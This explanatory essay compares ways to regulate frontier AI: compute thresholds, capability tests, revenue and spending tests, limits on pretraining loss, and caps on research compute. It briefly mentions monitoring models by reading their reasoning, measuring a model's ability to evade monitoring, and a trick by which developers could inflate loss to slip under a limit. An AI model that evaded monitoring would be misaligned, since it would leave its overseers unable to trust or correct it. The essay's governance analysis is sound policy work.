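On December 4, 2026, Anthropic gave the first direct evidence that leading models were already being trained with less compute than the threshold. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and some much less. He said the models below that level included some that advanced the frontier.

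*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes McCandlish's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, as California's definition does. The figure leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more, and guessed that several versions of the smaller Opus were below the threshold. A single model above the threshold is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer, but California's duties to publish a report on each new model and to report incidents apply only to the frontier models themselves.

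McCandlish said the rules did not cover an incident involving Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, because they relied on the compute threshold alone. Under SB 53, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report critical incidents with models below the threshold.

Anthropic called the 10^26 threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for models from large developers. Even a modest estimate of algorithmic progress is enough to justify this tenfold cut. The 10^26 figure dates from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, and an efficiency gain of only 2.4 times a year since then would have reduced the compute needed for a given capability tenfold. By the same formula, the compute needed would fall tenfold again in 0.8 to 2.1 years, so the lower threshold would also become outdated.

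David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that the lower proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP would burden companies far from the frontier. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, 100 times that threshold. Sacks argues that rules like these have fixed costs, which rich companies can absorb more easily than smaller rivals.

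The cost of a training run gives this some support. If an Nvidia H100 chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. Newer chips lower the price.

The 100-fold gap is less certain. Sacks spoke four days before Anthropic's statement, and the gap is less than tenfold for the Claude models that advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP. A revenue test would also address much of the objection, since it can exempt small companies regardless of how much compute they use. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently and would have more models between the two thresholds. McCandlish may be right about this, and Sacks may also be right that each additional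 duty costs a startup more relative to its size.

The disclosure is worse news for people who want international agreements on AI. backslashN points out that some proposals would let developers publish their algorithms freely, on the assumption that authorities could monitor every computing cluster large enough to use them dangerously. Authorities would have to monitor more clusters as the compute needed for a leading model falls.

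### Gains outside the count

Regulators can respond to algorithmic progress by lowering the compute threshold from time to time. Epoch AI, writing with policy researchers from Google DeepMind, considers changes in the training process harder to deal with. When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90 to 99% of training compute. Developers have since added other stages, and nobody has a good estimate of how much capability each one adds per operation.

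Distillation leaves the largest gap. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capability with about 3% of the training compute. If a regulator counts only the student's training compute, a developer can train a teacher above the threshold and release a student far below it. SB 53 counts the compute for whatever a developer does to "a preceding foundation model", which covers further training of the same model but apparently not a new model that learns from the old one's output. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025, before the governor's changes, covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for distillation cost more than $5 million.

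Synthetic data adds less to total training compute, at least on the available figures. Generating the synthetic text for Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, took only about 25% as much compute as pretraining. The EU counts such compute, but this affects only models already close to the threshold. Counting it also misses part of what the data contributed, because a stronger model, GPT-4o, wrote the text.

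Reinforcement learning can improve a model with little extra compute, so a compute threshold can miss the improvement even if the law counts every operation. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o1, which it thinks probably took less than 10% more compute. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and o1 scored 77%. On the hardest problems of a mathematics benchmark, the score rose from 50% to 95%. On that estimate, a regulator who adds up the operations would get nearly the same total for both models. However, part of the gain came from longer answers, and it is only a best guess that o1 was built on GPT-4o. Epoch AI finds that current rules also ignore the compute used to train a separate reward model, which a developer may use to grade the attempts.

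No training-compute threshold counts the compute a model uses when it runs. A model with a programming environment, web search and time to write at length can do much more than the same model answering immediately, with no additional training. A user or another company may add these tools long after the developer has finished counting training compute.

### Compute as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute thresholds while accepting most of these criticisms. They propose using compute only to find models that deserve a closer look. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold would notify the regulator and evaluate the model, and the results would determine what precautions to take. They also want regulators to update the threshold and add other measures as the technology changes.

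As a legal trigger, training compute has a combination of advantages that no other measure has. Developers have to reserve chips in advance, so they know roughly how much compute a run will use before it begins. Auditors can check the total afterwards, and the total means about the same thing at different companies. California's Department of Technology has to consider these points in its yearly review, including whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them and whether outsiders can verify this. The criteria therefore favor keeping some form of compute threshold, even if the number changes.

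In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argues against such thresholds because the relation between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold is likely to miss the risks it was meant to catch. Small models increasingly outperform much larger ones, and methods applied after pretraining can add a great deal of capability with little compute. In Hooker's view, policymakers who set a threshold overestimate how well they can predict what models can do at a given scale.

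Events since then have supported Hooker's factual claims, and the Claude models are a clear case of the failure Hooker described. They don't refute the idea of a filter, though. A filter can have a low threshold and still work despite many false alarms, as long as the first duty is light. Sacks's objection is strongest when the full set of duties begins at 10^25 FLOP, and would be much weaker if crossing that threshold required only a notification and a standard set of tests. But a filter fails when a dangerous model falls below the threshold, and lowering the threshold prevents this only until efficiency gains let developers train such a model with even less compute.

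A compute threshold fails when legislators credit compute with capability gains that came from better methods, data or post-training. The other proposals avoid that error, but each depends on its own judgment about what caused the gains.

### Capability tests

The most direct alternative is to test what a model can do. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a November announcement from the Governor of California, presents recommendations that go in this direction. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could also order a dangerous model shut down and cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors.

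Regulators who test a model's capabilities don't need to know why it improved, which is useful when experts can't agree on the cause. But a developer can't know before training whether a model will cross the capability threshold, and the model can cause harm inside the company before testing is finished. Testing every company's models also costs more than checking how much compute they used, so regulators may still want to use training compute to decide which models to test first.

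This approach fails if regulators mistake the effects of test conditions for the model's ability. A rising score can partly reflect practice with the test format, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found. A low score can hide a dangerous ability, because a model that usually fails on a single attempt may still be useful to an attacker who can make hundreds of attempts and check the results. Regulators would have to specify the tools, number of attempts and amount of output for each test, and revise all three as users find better ways to run the models.

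### Revenue and spending tests

A revenue test is simple to apply and spares small companies, which is why California and New York combine it with compute. The test depends on the assumption that only well-resourced companies can build dangerous models. This assumption would be wrong if a capability came mainly from a cheap method or from distilling someone else's model. A well-funded company with little revenue would also escape most of SB 53's duties, however much compute it used.

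Spending reflects a developer's work more closely than training compute does. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold and covers any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. The company-wide figure could include spending on failed experiments, teacher models and synthetic data, which a compute count for one finished model can miss.

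Spending thresholds go out of date even faster than compute thresholds, because chips become cheaper while training methods improve. An older forecast by the think tank CNAS estimated that the two trends together would cut the cost of training a given capability by a factor of about 1,000 in five years, or about 4 a year. At that rate, a capability that costs $100 million to train today would cost less than Michigan's $5 million threshold after about 2.2 years.

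California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, vetoed in 2024, combined compute with cost in its thresholds and would have adjusted the dollar amounts for inflation. Those amounts would have risen every year while the cost of any given capability fell. Unlike SB 53, the bill would have let a state agency reset the compute thresholds by regulation.

### Limits on pretraining loss

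Pachocki proposed a different kind of limit when he presented OpenAI's loss curve, which has fallen much faster since early 2026. Developers would agree on "common limits", based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Each limit would have a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal at length.

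A loss threshold avoids the main defect of a compute threshold, because loss falls when a developer finds a better architecture or cleans its data, even if compute stays the same. Tenobrus of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, considers loss a much better measure than compute alone because gains in compute efficiency seem to be a large part of the current acceleration.

How soon a developer would reach a limit depends on what caused that acceleration. At its 2026 rate, OpenAI would take about five months to go from a loss of 0.76 to 0.70, where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to begin. If the fast decline came from a backlog of improvements, as gw suggests, and the rate returns to about 0.04 a year, it would take a year and a half. The 0.70 level is also partly a guess. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities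 would appear at which loss.

Kaplan responded that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as a limit. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese site oaoage, lists them: loss doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning, developers can change the number by altering the training mix or the format of the evaluation, and a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

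Anthropic's models illustrate the first drawback. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index. On the same index, OpenAI's o1 scored 15.5 points above GPT-4o at equal loss. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cautions that the index scores come from different test configurations, which makes small differences unreliable, though a 15-point difference is not small. Ivanov similarly estimates that about half of recent progress in open models did not show up in lower loss.

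A limit on pretraining loss would fail if legislators or companies credited pretraining with capabilities that came from post-training. The limit might itself cause this failure, since developers who can't lower the loss would have more reason to improve post-training. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think today's base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

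A company could evade a legal threshold based on a model's loss by making the loss look worse. A model that never produces the letter Z gives every Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. In practice, a less obvious change would be enough. If a model gives one token in every thousand a probability of e^(−70), its average loss rises by about 0.07, so a model at 0.68 appears to be at 0.75, even though its other 999 predictions are as good as before. Auditors could look for such tricks in the code and the data, or briefly retrain the model to reveal what it can do. But some changes, such as a new tokenizer or a different training objective, have legitimate uses, and it may be unclear whether they count as cheating.

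Even if companies report honestly, their losses per token aren't comparable when they use different tokenizers. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token and makes Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. Suppose two models predict a 3,000-character file equally well, with a total loss of 700. If one tokenizer splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, the losses per token are 0.70 and 0.54, but both models have a loss of 0.23 per character. Measuring loss per character on a shared text would remove the problem, and Larsen and colleagues think a neutral third party could easily provide such a text.

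They worry most about what happens when a limit ends. Companies would keep finding better training methods without using them, and these could leak to others or produce a sudden jump in capability once the limit is lifted. They would therefore also like to restrict research into pretraining methods. They still support a loss limit as it stands, because it would gain time and give the industry a standard to improve on. Kaplan prefers to place independent evaluators inside the companies and combine measures of a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

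*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), co-written by one of the AI Futures researchers, also proposes limiting research itself. Companies would log all their computing work and cap the share that goes to improving capabilities. In the paper's example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and serving customers takes up 51%. With thorough audits, Dean and Larsen expect the error in the reported shares to be about 6%, even if a company tries to cheat. The cap would cover experiments, distillation and reinforcement learning, whatever each contributes to the finished model. It would slow progress much less if new methods come from ideas rather than experiments. About half of the innovations on Barnett's list needed no more compute than GPT-2's training, and a fifth of a large company's chips provide far more than that.
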